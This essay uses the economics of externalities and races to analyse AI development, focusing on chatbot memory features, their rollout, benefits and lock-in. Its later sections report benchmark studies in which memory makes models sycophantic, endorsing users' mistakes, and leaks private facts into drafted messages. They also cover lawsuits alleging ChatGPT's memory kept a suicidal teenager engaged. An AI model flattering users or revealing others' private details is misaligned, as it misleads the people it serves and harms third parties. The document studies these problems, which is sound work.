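# The Collective Action Problem in AI Development: Private Benefits and Shared Risks

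## Why private gains and shared costs come apart

In a collective action problem, each party does what is best for itself, and all of them end up worse off than if they had all held back. Overfishing is a familiar example. No single boat empties the sea, and a boat that stays in harbour only leaves more fish for the others. Several choices about artificial intelligence may have the same structure. A person who lets a chatbot keep a memory of them, a stored record that it uses in later conversations, gets the convenience at once. Any harm comes later, and some of it may fall on other people. The developer, the company that trains and offers the model, decides whether to release such a feature while its rivals face the same decision. All of these people can be sensible and well-meaning and still produce a result that none of them wanted.

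Many products do some harm to bystanders, but far too little to justify giving the products up. For about a century, economists have been trying to distinguish these cases from ones where the harm outweighs the benefits, mostly using smoke, cattle and fish as examples.

### Costs that nobody charges for

In *The Economics of Welfare*, the British economist Arthur Pigou distinguished the private net product of an investment, which is what the investor gets back, from its social net product, which also counts what other people gain or lose. Investors consider only the private product, so where the two differ, they invest too much in some activities and too little in others. In the typical case, one person sells a service to another and incidentally harms or helps third parties, who cannot be compensated for the harm or charged for the benefit. Economists now call such an effect an externality,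 meaning a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on people who did not make it.

Factory smoke was Pigou's best-documented example. He cited a 1918 investigation that compared a hundred working-class households in smoky Manchester with similar ones in clean Harrogate. The Manchester households spent an extra 7½ pence a week on fuel and washing materials. For a city of 750,000 people, that came to more than £290,000 a year, none of which the factory owners paid.

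Some losses to others are not externalities in the sense that matters here. When better machinery lowers the price of a good, the owners of the old machines lose money, but Pigou showed that buyers gain at least as much from the lower price. He criticized towns that held back electric lighting to protect their gasworks. By the same reasoning, a developer that loses customers to a rival's better chatbot has not suffered such an externality.

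Externalities can also be benefits, in which case people provide too little of what produces them. A lighthouse serves ships that pay no toll, and basic research, which Pigou thought the most important case, enriches people who never funded it. These are public goods, which everyone can use whether or not they helped provide them. According to Dasdan's summary in *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), Mancur Olson's 1965 work on collective action explains that rational individuals contribute too little to public goods because each gets the benefit anyway and so prefers that others pay. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) applies this to AI safety, where a company gains when its competitors improve their security but would rather not bear the expense itself.

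While Olson studied why people contribute too little to shared goods, Garrett Hardin's 1968 article "The Tragedy of the Commons" describes why they overuse shared resources. If anyone may graze animals on a common pasture, each herder keeps the whole value of an extra animal and bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass. Herders therefore add animals until the pasture is ruined, even though all of them would have preferred a rule that saved it.

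### Three gaps

In AI, these ideas apply to three pairs of interests that are easy to confuse. One pair is the user's interests and everyone else's. They differ because of a simple externality, in which the user gets the benefit and other people bear part of the cost.

A user's choice can also impose a cost on their own later self, which is called an internality when they underweight it in choosing. *Motivation must be Momentary* (2006) connects this kind of inner conflict with hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight of a future event falls steeply over the first short delay and slowly after that. In the usual formula, an event of size A that is D days away has a present weight of A/(1 + kD), where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 and a convenience brings a benefit of 10 on the day of use and a cost of 15 the day after. Ten days ahead, the benefit weighs 10/11, or about 0.9, and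 the cost 15/12, or 1.25, so the person decides not to use it. On the day itself, the benefit weighs 10 and the cost only 7.5, so the person uses it. Discounting at a constant rate never produces this reversal, because extra delay shrinks both weights by the same factor.

Not every later cost is an internality. Theorists disagree about whether discounting the future is irrational, and someone who understands a later cost and accepts it has made a choice. Gradual cases are harder. Grey and Segerie describe people handing one mental task after another to AI, each time for good reason, until they lack the skill to manage without it. As a precedent, they cite the effect of satellite navigation on people's sense of direction. The AI case is a projection, and they say only that it could happen.

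A developer can also gain from spending that does not benefit the industry as a whole. Pigou noticed that when two rivals spend equally on advertising to take each other's customers, the result is the same as if neither had spent anything, though each has a private reason to spend. He compared such spending with national armaments. He acknowledged that not all advertising cancels out, since some of it tells people about things they want. A new AI feature may likewise be worth having whichever developer releases it. But a developer's desire to keep up with a rival is not evidence that the feature is worth its cost.

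### A million users

The gap between a user's interests and everyone else's is easiest to see with numbers. The numbers here are made up for a hypothetical product and chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose that a million people can each adopt a feature. Adoption gives the adopter 10 and costs society 15, spread evenly over all million people, so the adopter's own share of the cost is 0.000015. Adopting therefore leaves a person better off by 9.999985 whatever the others do, and everyone adopts. Each person then bears a share of a million separate costs. These shares add up to 15, so each person ends at 10 − 15 = −5. If nobody had adopted, each would have stayed at 0. A person who refuses alone gives up the 10 and still bears almost all of the 15.

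If a share s of the population has adopted the feature, each adopter's net gain is 10 − 15s, which stays positive until two thirds have adopted. Until then, every user can truthfully report being better off than before the feature existed, even though each adoption lowers the population's total by 5.

Now let the social cost of each adoption be 5. Each person still gains 10 from adopting and bears a negligible share of the cost of their own adoption. But when everyone adopts, each person ends at +5, so restraint would make them all worse off. The dividing line is a social cost of 10. Reasoning about incentives can't show which side of it a real feature falls on, and neither can the feature's popularity, since people adopt in both cases. The size and distribution of the harm are empirical questions. If some users gain 40 from the feature, their adoption is worthwhile even at a social cost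 of 15, and universal abstention would be the wrong goal.

### Why the response to a harm is weak

People respond less to a harm when each bears only a small share of it, even if the total is large. Few Manchester households would have gone to court over 7½ pence a week. According to Dasdan's summary, Thomas Schelling's work on games with many players adds that people have more reason to abandon restraint as their number grows, because each person's restraint benefits that person less. With only two people in the invented example, each would bear 7.5 of the cost of their own adoption, so adopting would bring a net gain of just 2.5. With a million people, the net gain is nearly the full 10.

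People give less weight to a harm that is years away, and by the time it is clear, they may have come to depend on whatever causes it. Grey and Segerie discuss this second problem as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, society can still change its course but knows too little about the consequences. Once the consequences are clear, the technology is so embedded that changing it is expensive and disruptive.

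Doubt about what caused a harm can also delay making anyone pay for it. Pigou believed that factory work by mothers around the time of childbirth injured their infants' health, but the statistics sometimes showed a low or even negative correlation between such work and infant mortality. He attributed this to poverty, which also harms infants, because families in which the mother stayed at home were often poorer still. He may well have been right, but someone who was wrong could offer the same kind of explanation, and nobody has to pay while the argument continues. Grey and Segerie attribute the success of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone depletion, partly to a clear scientific consensus, along with available substitutes and financial help for poorer countries. It would be hard to reach such a consensus about a decline in people's judgement or writing that appeared after they took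 up chatbots, because the decline would have many other possible causes.

### Bargains and local rules

Pigou thought that the state could close such gaps between private gains and shared costs with taxes and subsidies. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) objected that this tradition had misdescribed the problem. Harm is reciprocal, because protecting the neighbours from a factory harms the factory and its customers. The task is therefore "to avoid the more serious harm" (quoted in Fraser Institute, *Resolving Disputes*, 2023).

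Coase also argued that the parties may deal with such harm themselves. Suppose a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land, and a third steer would destroy another $3 worth of crops. If the law makes the rancher liable, he counts that $3 as a cost of the steer. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to keep the herd at two, and he gives up that money if he refuses. Either way, he keeps the third steer only if it is worth more to him than the damage, so the law determines who pays whom but doesn't change the size of the herd.

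All this assumes that bargaining costs nothing, which Coase himself called "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. In the example of the million users, an adoption is worth 10 to the adopter and costs the population 15, so any payment between 10 and 15 to forgo it would leave both sides better off. But stopping a single adoption would take a million tiny contributions, and each contributor would do better to let the rest pay, which is Olson's problem again. Coase granted that regulation might do better than the market where very many people are involved, as with smoke, though he thought that economists generally overrated regulation and that doing nothing was often cheapest.

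Elinor Ostrom answered Hardin in *Governing the Commons* with cases of communities that had looked after shared resources without rules from above. Wikipedia's article *Tragedy of the commons* links her 2009 Nobel prize to this finding. Hardin's pasture fails because anyone can use it. Dasdan lists the conditions under which Ostrom found that self-government works: small groups, clear boundaries, the ability to monitor, and sanctions that rise with the offence. A million strangers using chatbots meet hardly any of these conditions. The developers of the most capable models are at least few, so one might expect them to find restraint easier.

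### Two developers

Whether firms hold back depends on what each could gain by going ahead alone. In a hypothetical example, two firms split a market worth 100. If one firm ships a new feature alone, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. If either firm ships, each later loses an amount H, perhaps through a scandal or a collapse of public trust.

| Firm A | Firm B | Payoffs (A, B) | With H = 15 | With H = 25 |
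|---|---|---|---|---|
| holds back | holds back | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| ships | holds back | 70 − H, 30 − H | 55, 15 | 45, 5 |
| holds back | ships | 30 − H, 70 − H | 15, 55 | 5, 45 |
| ships | ships | 50 − H, 50 − H | 35, 35 | 25, 25 |

When H is 15, shipping is the better choice whatever the rival does. It yields 55 rather than 50 if the rival holds back, and 35 rather than 15 if the rival ships. Both therefore ship and get 35, though both would have preferred the 50 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer joint cooperation to the result. Grey and Segerie describe competition over safety testing in much the same terms. One company reduces its testing to get ahead, the others do the same, and all of them end up in about the same relative position with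 less safety than they wanted.

With H at 25, a firm whose rival holds back gets 50 by holding back too and only 45 by shipping. If the rival ships, the firm gets 25 by shipping and only 5 by holding back. This is a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate only if the other does. It is named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Holding back is now stable if both firms expect it, but so is shipping. If a firm thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is the better choice only when p × H is greater than 20. At H = 25 the firm has to be more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will hold back, and even at H = 40 it has to be more than 50 per cent sure.

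The two games need different remedies. In the stag hunt, a firm will hold back if it has believable assurance that its rival will too. In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm does better by shipping even if it fully trusts its rival's promise to hold back, so restraint requires a change in the payoffs.

This analysis depends heavily on the assumption that a release by either firm imposes all of H on both. H is therefore a weakest-link risk, set by the least careful party rather than by the average, so a firm gains nothing by holding back once its rival has released. If each release instead did separate damage to both firms, damage above 20 per release would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did, and the game would no longer be a stag hunt.

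H also includes only the losses that fall on the firms themselves. However large the harm to the public, the game can remain a prisoner's dilemma if the firms' own share of it stays below 20. Doubt can have the same effect, because a firm that thinks a loss of 25 is 60 per cent likely counts it as 15. Doubt at one firm is enough to make both ship. If firm A believes that H is 15, it will ship. Firm B may be convinced that H is 25, but if it sees what A is about to do, it will ship as well, since a payoff of 25 is better than 5.

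Real firms face this choice more than once, which can make cooperation possible. Suppose the game with H = 15 repeats forever, and each firm holds back until the other ships, then ships in every later round. A firm that ships first gains an extra 5 once but loses 15 in every later round, so restraint lasts as long as each firm values the next round at least a quarter as much as the current one. Published models of AI races use more complex versions of this choice. In a preliminary paper, Dasdan doubts that repetition helps in AI development, because the standard result requires patient players, endless rounds and actions that everyone can see. This doubt is reasonable at least where a developer can train a model in secret or believes that a single release could decide the market permanently.

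## Chatbot memory: why users want it and developers ship it

Chatbot memory saves users from explaining the same things in every conversation, and it gives developers a product that people may be slower to leave. How much either group gains is less clear, because companies have released memory features much faster than anyone has published measurements of them.

### How memory works

The language model behind a chatbot carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. Its answers depend on its weights, the numbers set during training, and on the prompt, the text it receives before it answers. The prompt contains the conversation so far and some instructions from the company, known as the system prompt. When a new conversation begins, the prompt no longer includes the old one, so the old one has no further effect.

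Memory puts some of the missing text back in the prompt. Ireri (2025), in *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember*, explains that the information is stored in external files rather than in the model itself. The first version in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, was very simple. According to Willison (2024), in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, OpenAI added a tool called "bio" to the system prompt. When the model sent this tool a message, the software saved it as a note and included the note in the prompt of later conversations. Suppose a user mentions that she is a vegetarian, and the model saves this. When she asks for dinner ideas a month later, the prompt contains both the note and her question, so the model can answer much as if she had typed both.

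Saved notes leave out whatever the model didn't write down at the time, so ChatGPT can also look through past chats. In an example from OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*, a user who once said that they like Thai food later asks what to have for lunch, and the software may add the earlier remark to the new conversation. It searches only when older material is likely to help, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*.

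The newest method is a running summary. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a system, launched by the company in June 2026, in which a background process draws on many conversations to keep the summary up to date. For example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that the user went there in July 2026. Under the older system, a user who had returned home to California might ask for a takeaway and get a list of restaurants in Singapore.

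None of these methods changes the model's weights, so two people whose chatbots remember very different things about them can be using the same model. Their chats can still affect later models, because OpenAI may train on chats and remembered details from personal accounts unless the user switches that off.

User memory also differs from the notes that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, keep for their own work. Such a note might record a way around a software fault. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, has a feature of this kind that is also called dreaming. The website Glasp reports that the legal AI company Harvey saw task completion rise roughly sixfold in tests when its agents could carry such workarounds from one session to the next. This result concerns remembering how to do a job, so it is little evidence of the value of remembering a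 person.

### The releases and their defaults

OpenAI began testing memory on 13 February 2024 with a small share of its free users and $20-a-month Plus subscribers. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) said users could turn it off at any time. That spring the company extended it to all Plus subscribers except those in Europe and South Korea, according to VentureBeat's *How to use ChatGPT's new memory feature, temporary chats and chat history*. Free users got saved memories in September 2024.

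Google followed in November 2024 with the first memory features for its chatbot Gemini, available to paying subscribers, according to BGR. On 13 February 2025, Google went further than OpenAI had, announcing that Gemini could now use relevant past chats in its answers (Citron, 2025, *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*). Users could delete their history or turn off the activity record.

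OpenAI introduced its own version on 10 April 2025, starting with paying users. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it pointed towards "ai systems that get to know you over your life", as quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT can now remember all your past conversations*. People who had already opted out of memory stayed opted out. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added long-term memory the same month, and Anthropic enabled its models to recall past conversations in August, according to Ireri.

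On 3 June 2025, OpenAI began giving free users a lighter version of its chatbot memory that covered only recent conversations. Ireri notes that it was on by default except in the EU. By October 2025, Google's chatbot memory was also on unless the user opted out.

The main later changes to ChatGPT's memory appear in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, which run to the end of October 2026.

| Date | Change | Who got it | Default and exceptions |
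|---|---|---|---|
| 15 Oct 2025 | ChatGPT ranks saved memories and moves minor ones to the background | Plus and Pro, worldwide, on the web | Automatic, with an off switch |
| 15 Jan 2026 | More reliable search for details in past chats | Plus and Pro, worldwide | Works only with chat history switched on |
| 5 May 2026 | Better use of past chats, files and Gmail; a list of sources under the answer | Plus and Pro; the source list on all consumer plans | Gmail only if the user connects it |
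| 4 June 2026 | Automatically updated memories with a readable summary | Plus and Pro in the US, then other plans and countries | Automatic; users can return to the saved list |
| 12 June 2026 | One control that deletes the summary's memories and turns memory off | All users with the summary, on the web first | The user has to select it |
| 13 Aug 2026 | Computer History, a log of activity in Mac apps and websites that ChatGPT can consult | Pro, Business and Enterprise | Off; Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK got it a week later |
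| 14 Aug 2026 | Existing projects can keep their memory separate from other chats | All plans | Shared projects always keep it separate |
| 27 Aug 2026 | Temporary chats can use existing memories | Gradual release | Off unless the user chooses it at the start |
| 20 Oct 2026 | Locked chats, which a PIN hides from the ordinary history | Free, Go, Plus and Pro, gradually | The user has to lock each chat |

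A locked chat can still draw on ordinary memory, but messages the user sends while it is locked don't feed into other chats. OpenAI also leaves the new memory system off by default in its healthcare workspaces and in business workspaces set up for regulated work. Ordinary customers in most countries, however, have memory unless they turn it off.

### Did the companies copy each other?

Google followed OpenAI, then overtook it, and OpenAI caught up exactly eight weeks later. The sequence looks like a race. Ireri's suggestion that xAI added memory "perhaps to keep pace with OpenAI and Google" is plausible, but it is a guess about motive.

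The eight-week gap is weaker evidence of copying than it looks. When Google launched its recall of past chats, TestingCatalog's *Gemini can now summarize and link past chats with recall feature* reported that OpenAI was already developing something similar, so OpenAI didn't get the idea from Google's launch. OpenAI may still have hurried, since its feature came in April and TestingCatalog had thought it might arrive the following year. But that was an outsider's guess, and it may simply have been wrong.

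The same problem arises with the two systems called dreaming. Glasp points out that OpenAI released its consumer version four weeks after Anthropic released its version for agents. According to OpenAI's own history of the feature, however, the first version dates to April 2025, so the order of these releases doesn't show that OpenAI copied Anthropic. OpenAI may have chosen the name later, but it was building memories from past chats in the background before Anthropic's release.

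Falling costs could also lead to similar release dates without any copying, because companies waiting for the same kind of feature to become affordable will tend to release it at around the same time. OpenAI says that a good enough version of dreaming became practical for free users only after it cut the computing needed to serve them by a factor of about five.

Only the companies' internal plans, not their public release dates, could show whether any of them copied another. Either way, a company that waits risks losing customers, like the firm that holds back alone in the two-firm example.

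### What users gain

OpenAI's main example is an underwater photographer who asks what to buy for automatic flash control. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the photographer to check compatibility. With memory, it names a part that fits the photographer's camera housing and one of their two flash models, and warns that probably no single part will work fully with both flashes.

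The photographer could have got the same help by listing their equipment, so memory saved them a sentence or two. Memory is worth more when the user wouldn't have thought to mention the relevant fact. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a Singapore itinerary, and memory supplies their liking for wildlife photography and need for strong air conditioning. For many questions, memory adds nothing. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced quick answers, which don't use memory, for common factual questions.

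The published measurements come from OpenAI's own tests. The recall test measures how often the model correctly uses a fact about the user when it needs that fact to answer a prompt well. Glasp gives the success rates as 41.5 per cent for the saved memories of 2024, 67.9 per cent for the 2025 system and 82.8 per cent for the 2026 one. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, success at following preferences rose from 55.3 to 71.3 per cent between 2025 and 2026, and accuracy on questions where the passage of time matters rose from 52.2 to 75.1 per cent.

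These are large improvements, though the newest system still failed about a quarter of the time-sensitive prompts. The tests also measure the quality of the answers, not how much they help users. A chatbot that correctly recalls someone's camera may save them ten minutes or ten seconds. A company could measure the benefit by turning memory on for a random half of willing users and comparing the two groups' satisfaction and time spent on the same tasks. OpenAI's announcements include no such results and no measure of accessibility, although memory could matter more to someone who finds typing difficult than to the average user.

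Storing a preference doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it, either. In *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, Joshi (2025) describes repeatedly telling ChatGPT to ask reflective questions one at a time. The instruction was in its saved memories, but ChatGPT didn't reliably follow it. This is one person's experience with an older system, but it fits the modest 2025 score for following preferences.

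There is better evidence that some people accept trading data for convenience. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that more than 70 per cent of people using its health feature let ChatGPT consult their connected health data without asking each time. These people had already chosen to connect the data, so they aren't typical of all users. OpenAI cited their choice when it changed the default for new connections to let ChatGPT consult the data without asking, unless users have changed their general settings. Some future users will therefore have the permission on without having chosen it, so the same percentage will be weaker evidence of what people want.

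### What developers gain

Memory gives developers a better product to sell. Joshi notes that developers want to make personalization a core feature because people are more likely to find a personalized assistant useful. OpenAI also charges for more memory. By the end of October 2025, it offered its cheaper subscription, Go, in 98 countries, with "longer memory" as one of the advantages over the free plan. In June 2026, it doubled the memory capacity of its Plus and Pro plans.

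On ChatGPT's free and Go plans, memory can also help sell advertising. OpenAI began testing ads in the US in February 2026 and extended them to Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the UK by June. If the user has ad personalization switched on, OpenAI may choose ads based partly on past chats and memories. Advertisers see only totals, such as views and clicks, not the chats. Users can also benefit from better-chosen ads, so this revenue isn't necessarily their loss.

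Other features give people a reason to leave memory on. Pulse, a daily briefing that OpenAI offered to Pro subscribers until mid-2026, required both saved memories and chat history, as did an end-of-year review of each person's conversations. Computer History also requires memory. Someone who turns memory off therefore loses such features as well as the convenience of not repeating themselves. This makes opting out less attractive, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI designed the requirements for that purpose, because personalized products need information about the person.

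### Does memory lock users in?

A switching cost is what a user loses by moving to a rival product. If each conversation makes a chatbot more useful to a particular person, a rival has to be better by a growing margin to win that person over. OpenAI told users in April 2025 that ChatGPT becomes more useful the more they use it. That improvement would give users a good reason to stay, and it would also create a switching cost.

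Switching to a rival chatbot doesn't necessarily keep getting harder the longer someone uses the first one. Old facts go out of date, and the hundredth conversation probably reveals less than the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user adds 30 useful facts a month and that a tenth of the stored facts become useless each month. The total levels off at 300, where the monthly loss equals the monthly gain. A user who starts again with a rival has about 157 facts stored there after seven months (300 × (1 − 0.9⁷)). On these assumptions, switching is a nuisance for most of a year, but it is no harder after ten years than after five.

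Users can also take some of the record to another chatbot by asking ChatGPT what it remembers, or opening the memory summary, and copying the text. Moving to ChatGPT has become easier too, because in July 2026 OpenAI raised the limit on custom instructions, where people describe themselves and how they want it to answer, from 1,500 to 5,000 characters for paying users. That is enough for someone's job, family, diet and current projects. If a chatbot's memory of someone consists mainly of such facts, switching takes a few minutes.

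The rest is harder to move. OpenAI says the summary may omit details, while ChatGPT can draw on past chats without a separate storage limit. In 2025, Joshi found that the information ChatGPT reported having didn't fully match its list of saved memories. A rival's import tool can spare the user the copying, but it can transfer only what the first company lets the user see or download. Even with a complete archive, the new company's chatbot may give different answers because its software will select different passages.

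Privacy protections can have the same effect. People can use their ChatGPT account to sign in to some other companies' products, which then receive their name, email address and profile picture but not ChatGPT's memory of them. Most users presumably prefer this, but it also keeps the record with OpenAI unless the user moves it, which is one reason portability has become a question for lawmakers.

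A user who stays because the answers are better loses nothing, but a problem arises if the terms later get worse. Suppose rebuilding the record elsewhere would take someone $60 worth of time and trouble. The company could then charge $4 a month more than an equally good rival, and the user would still do better to stay over the next year. If the user gave this risk too little weight when they first left memory on, the extra cost is an internality. Free users in the US had been building up saved memories for more than a year when ads arrived in 2026, but it is unknown whether any of them put up with the ads because of those memories.

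Comparing people with long and short records wouldn't answer that question, because those who like ChatGPT most will have the longest records and be the least likely to leave anyway. The staged release of June 2026 offers a better test, because paying users in the US got the new memory weeks before those in other countries. OpenAI could check whether cancellations fell in the US first.

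## Chatbot memory: what it costs, and whom

Besides lock-in, critics worry that chatbot memory encourages flattery, reveals private facts, makes people dependent and gives companies power over their customers. The evidence is strongest for flattery and leaks, though most of it comes from artificial tests. Claims about dependence rest largely on allegations in court, and claims about society are mostly conjecture.

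### Flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. A chatbot without memory can flatter only the beliefs that come up in the current conversation, but *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that memory allows a belief to affect the answer even if the user doesn't repeat it. Someone who said in March that they had a talent for picking shares might get a more favorable assessment of a risky purchase in June.

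*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot as they normally would, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile and gave it to five models along with ten requests for advice. The requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and in all ten cases the forum had decided that they were. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it didn't even hint that the person was in the wrong.

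The table shows how often each model gave a sycophantic answer without context, and the estimated percentage-point change when it had the memory profile or the full conversations.

| Model | No context | With memory profile | With full conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 | +12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 | +2 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |
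| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | no significant change | +25 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 | +4 |

The profile made three of the five models more sycophantic, and Gemini's share of sycophantic answers rose from a minority to roughly three quarters. The full conversations contained everything in the profile and more, yet had a much smaller effect on these three models. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalize, which came with the profile, may matter more than the information the model has about the user. If they are right, a developer could prevent much of the sycophancy by rewriting that instruction, without giving up memory.

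Part of the effect of long conversations did not depend on the user. When the researchers gave the models unrelated machine-written conversations of the same length, sycophancy still rose by 15 points in Llama and 9 in Gemini.

These numbers don't apply directly to ChatGPT or Gemini as people use them. Outside researchers can't turn on the companies' own memory systems through the programming interface, so Jain and colleagues built a simple one. They also used another model, GPT-4o, to classify the answers, and its labels matched the majority view of three human judges about 81 per cent of the time.

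In a separate test, the students rated how closely two models' explanations of US policy matched their own political views. Access to a student's conversations made no significant difference on its own. But students rated the match a quarter to half a point closer on a four-point scale when a model had inferred their views very accurately than when it had inferred nothing about them. A longer record of conversations would presumably give a model more chances to infer a student's views.

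Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, reported far more alarming figures. They tested 18 models on invented users with 4 to 16 stored memories, and the median model failed 97 per cent of the sycophancy samples. That figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary users get flattered, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that triggered the failure, and they counted a sample as failed if any one of three answers was bad. Under this rule, a model could fail 97 per cent of samples with only a third of its answers bad. The benchmark is better evidence that stored memories contribute to sycophancy, since failures fell substantially when the researchers removed them.

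They also tried to fix the problem by letting through only memories that closely resembled the user's question. Average sycophancy fell from 88 to 14 per cent, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20 to 97 per cent, so the filter removed nearly all the benefit of memory. Better models may reduce this trade-off. GPT-5.2 failed 59 per cent of the sycophancy samples and 23 per cent of those testing the use of helpful memories, while the older Llama 3.3 did worse on both, at 82 and 55 per cent.

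Memory can also preserve a correction. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), a memory system called Zep was sycophantic on 24.8 per cent of moral questions when the assistant had supported the user's mistake in the earlier conversation, but on 15.7 per cent when the assistant had challenged the mistake. When users had admitted the mistake themselves, sycophancy dropped sharply in every memory system tested.

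Other evidence supports Jain's findings. *OP-Bench* (2026) compared answers with and without memory and found that those with memory were worded more deferentially, whatever the user's background. OpenAI has acknowledged that memory can worsen flattery in some cases. Memory probably makes many models more sycophantic, but the results for GPT 5.1 suggest that it doesn't have to.

### Facts in the wrong place

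The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity defines a privacy violation as a flow of information that breaks the norms of its setting. For example, a doctor should know what medication a patient takes, but a landlord usually should not. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) applied the theory to chatbot memory in *CIMemories*. They invented ten people with an average of 147 personal facts each and asked models to write messages on their behalf, for example to a bank or an employer. Some of these facts were necessary for each message, while others were inappropriate to include.

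The researchers measured the share of facts that each model revealed inappropriately at least once across all the tasks, with five attempts at each. GPT-4o leaked 15 per cent, but its messages included only 44 per cent of the information they needed. Qwen-3 32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, included 58 per cent and leaked 69 per cent. GPT-5's messages were almost as complete as Qwen's, and it leaked only 25 per cent, so a useful message doesn't require as much leaking as Qwen's results showed. But GPT-5 had an advantage because the researchers had also used it to decide which facts were inappropriate to share.

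Some of the leaks were bizarre. One message to a landlord mentioned that the tenant's nursing licence had been suspended, and another, to an emergency room, mentioned a withheld bonus of $3,500.

With one attempt per task, GPT-5's leaks rose from 0.1 per cent of facts after one task to 9.6 per cent after 40. The measure counts a fact as leaked for good after a single slip, so the total can rise without the model becoming more careless, and it can never fall. If each fact had a constant 0.25 per cent chance of leaking in each task, about the same share would have leaked after 40 tasks (1 − 0.9975⁴⁰ ≈ 0.095). But the total is what matters to the user, because a landlord who has read about the suspension won't forget it when the next message leaves it out.

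In a separate test on five of the invented people, the researchers added more inappropriate facts to memory and kept the number of necessary ones fixed. Leaks increased, and the messages got no more complete. Training can also make leaks worse. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned to be more helpful may volunteer details of an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

All of these tests score what the model writes, but most people would presumably delete the bonus before sending the message. The risk is greater when someone sends a draft without reading it, or when an agent sends messages on its own.

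### Dependence and the Raine lawsuit

A chatbot that remembers someone's troubles may be harder to give up than one that has to be told them again. The main trials of emotional reliance on chatbots didn't test this. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) scored dependence from 1 to 5, based on people's distress at separation from the chatbot and their sense of needing it, but the trial varied text versus voice and the topic of conversation, not memory. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a 28-day trial and lists personalization, including memory, among the things its researchers would vary if they ran it again.

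*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games. In a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial ended, 14 of the 65 respondents from the chatbot group had kept using the chatbot, while 40 of the 65 from the word-game group had kept playing. This is mildly reassuring about chatbots in general, although people can play a word game every day without feeling attached to it.

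*Tailored to you* (2026) included a group whose chatbot had memory. If memory led people to share things or make decisions they later regretted, one would expect this group to report more regret than the control group, but there was no detectable difference. The estimate was 0.08 with a standard error of the same size, so a small increase remains possible, but one above about a quarter of a standard deviation is unlikely. The group also didn't find the chatbot more competent or its answers more appropriate, which is disappointing for anyone who expects memory to bring large benefits. However, people can't regret a harm they haven't noticed, and a slow loss of independence could easily go unnoticed.

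The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. According to Ireri, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT's memory, which was on by default, "stockpiled intimate personal details" and built a psychological profile that kept Adam engaged.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company responded by blaming his misuse of the product and arguing that the complaint quotes his chats selectively. It also claimed that he told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts since age 11, long before he used it. The logs OpenAI cites are under seal, so outsiders can't check either side's account of them.

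In November 2025, plaintiffs filed seven more suits in California. By April 2026, the state court had combined a related case with a dozen others, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced another three suits that October. None of this establishes whether ChatGPT contributed to Raine's death. Even a verdict against OpenAI might not settle whether memory played a role, because a chatbot can give dangerous answers within one long conversation without using memory.

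### People outside the conversation

Many facts about a user are also facts about somebody else. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for advice about his sister's drinking, and the chatbot saves a note about it. OpenAI's guidance, which Ireri quotes, tells users to avoid entering information they wouldn't want remembered. The sister can't follow that guidance or delete the note, and she probably doesn't know the note exists. Her brother gets better answers because of the note, but she bears part of the risk.

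People have always discussed absent relatives with their friends, usually without much harm, but a chatbot's stored note lasts, and the software may bring it up in an unrelated setting. No one knows how often this hurts anyone. The life events in *CIMemories* include a spouse's infidelity, so some of its leaks would embarrass two people, but the benchmark doesn't count the harm to each separately. In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, DeChant (2025) imagines someone using a household robot's memories to spy on the people they live with. This is conjecture, though a log of activity on a shared computer might be used the same way.

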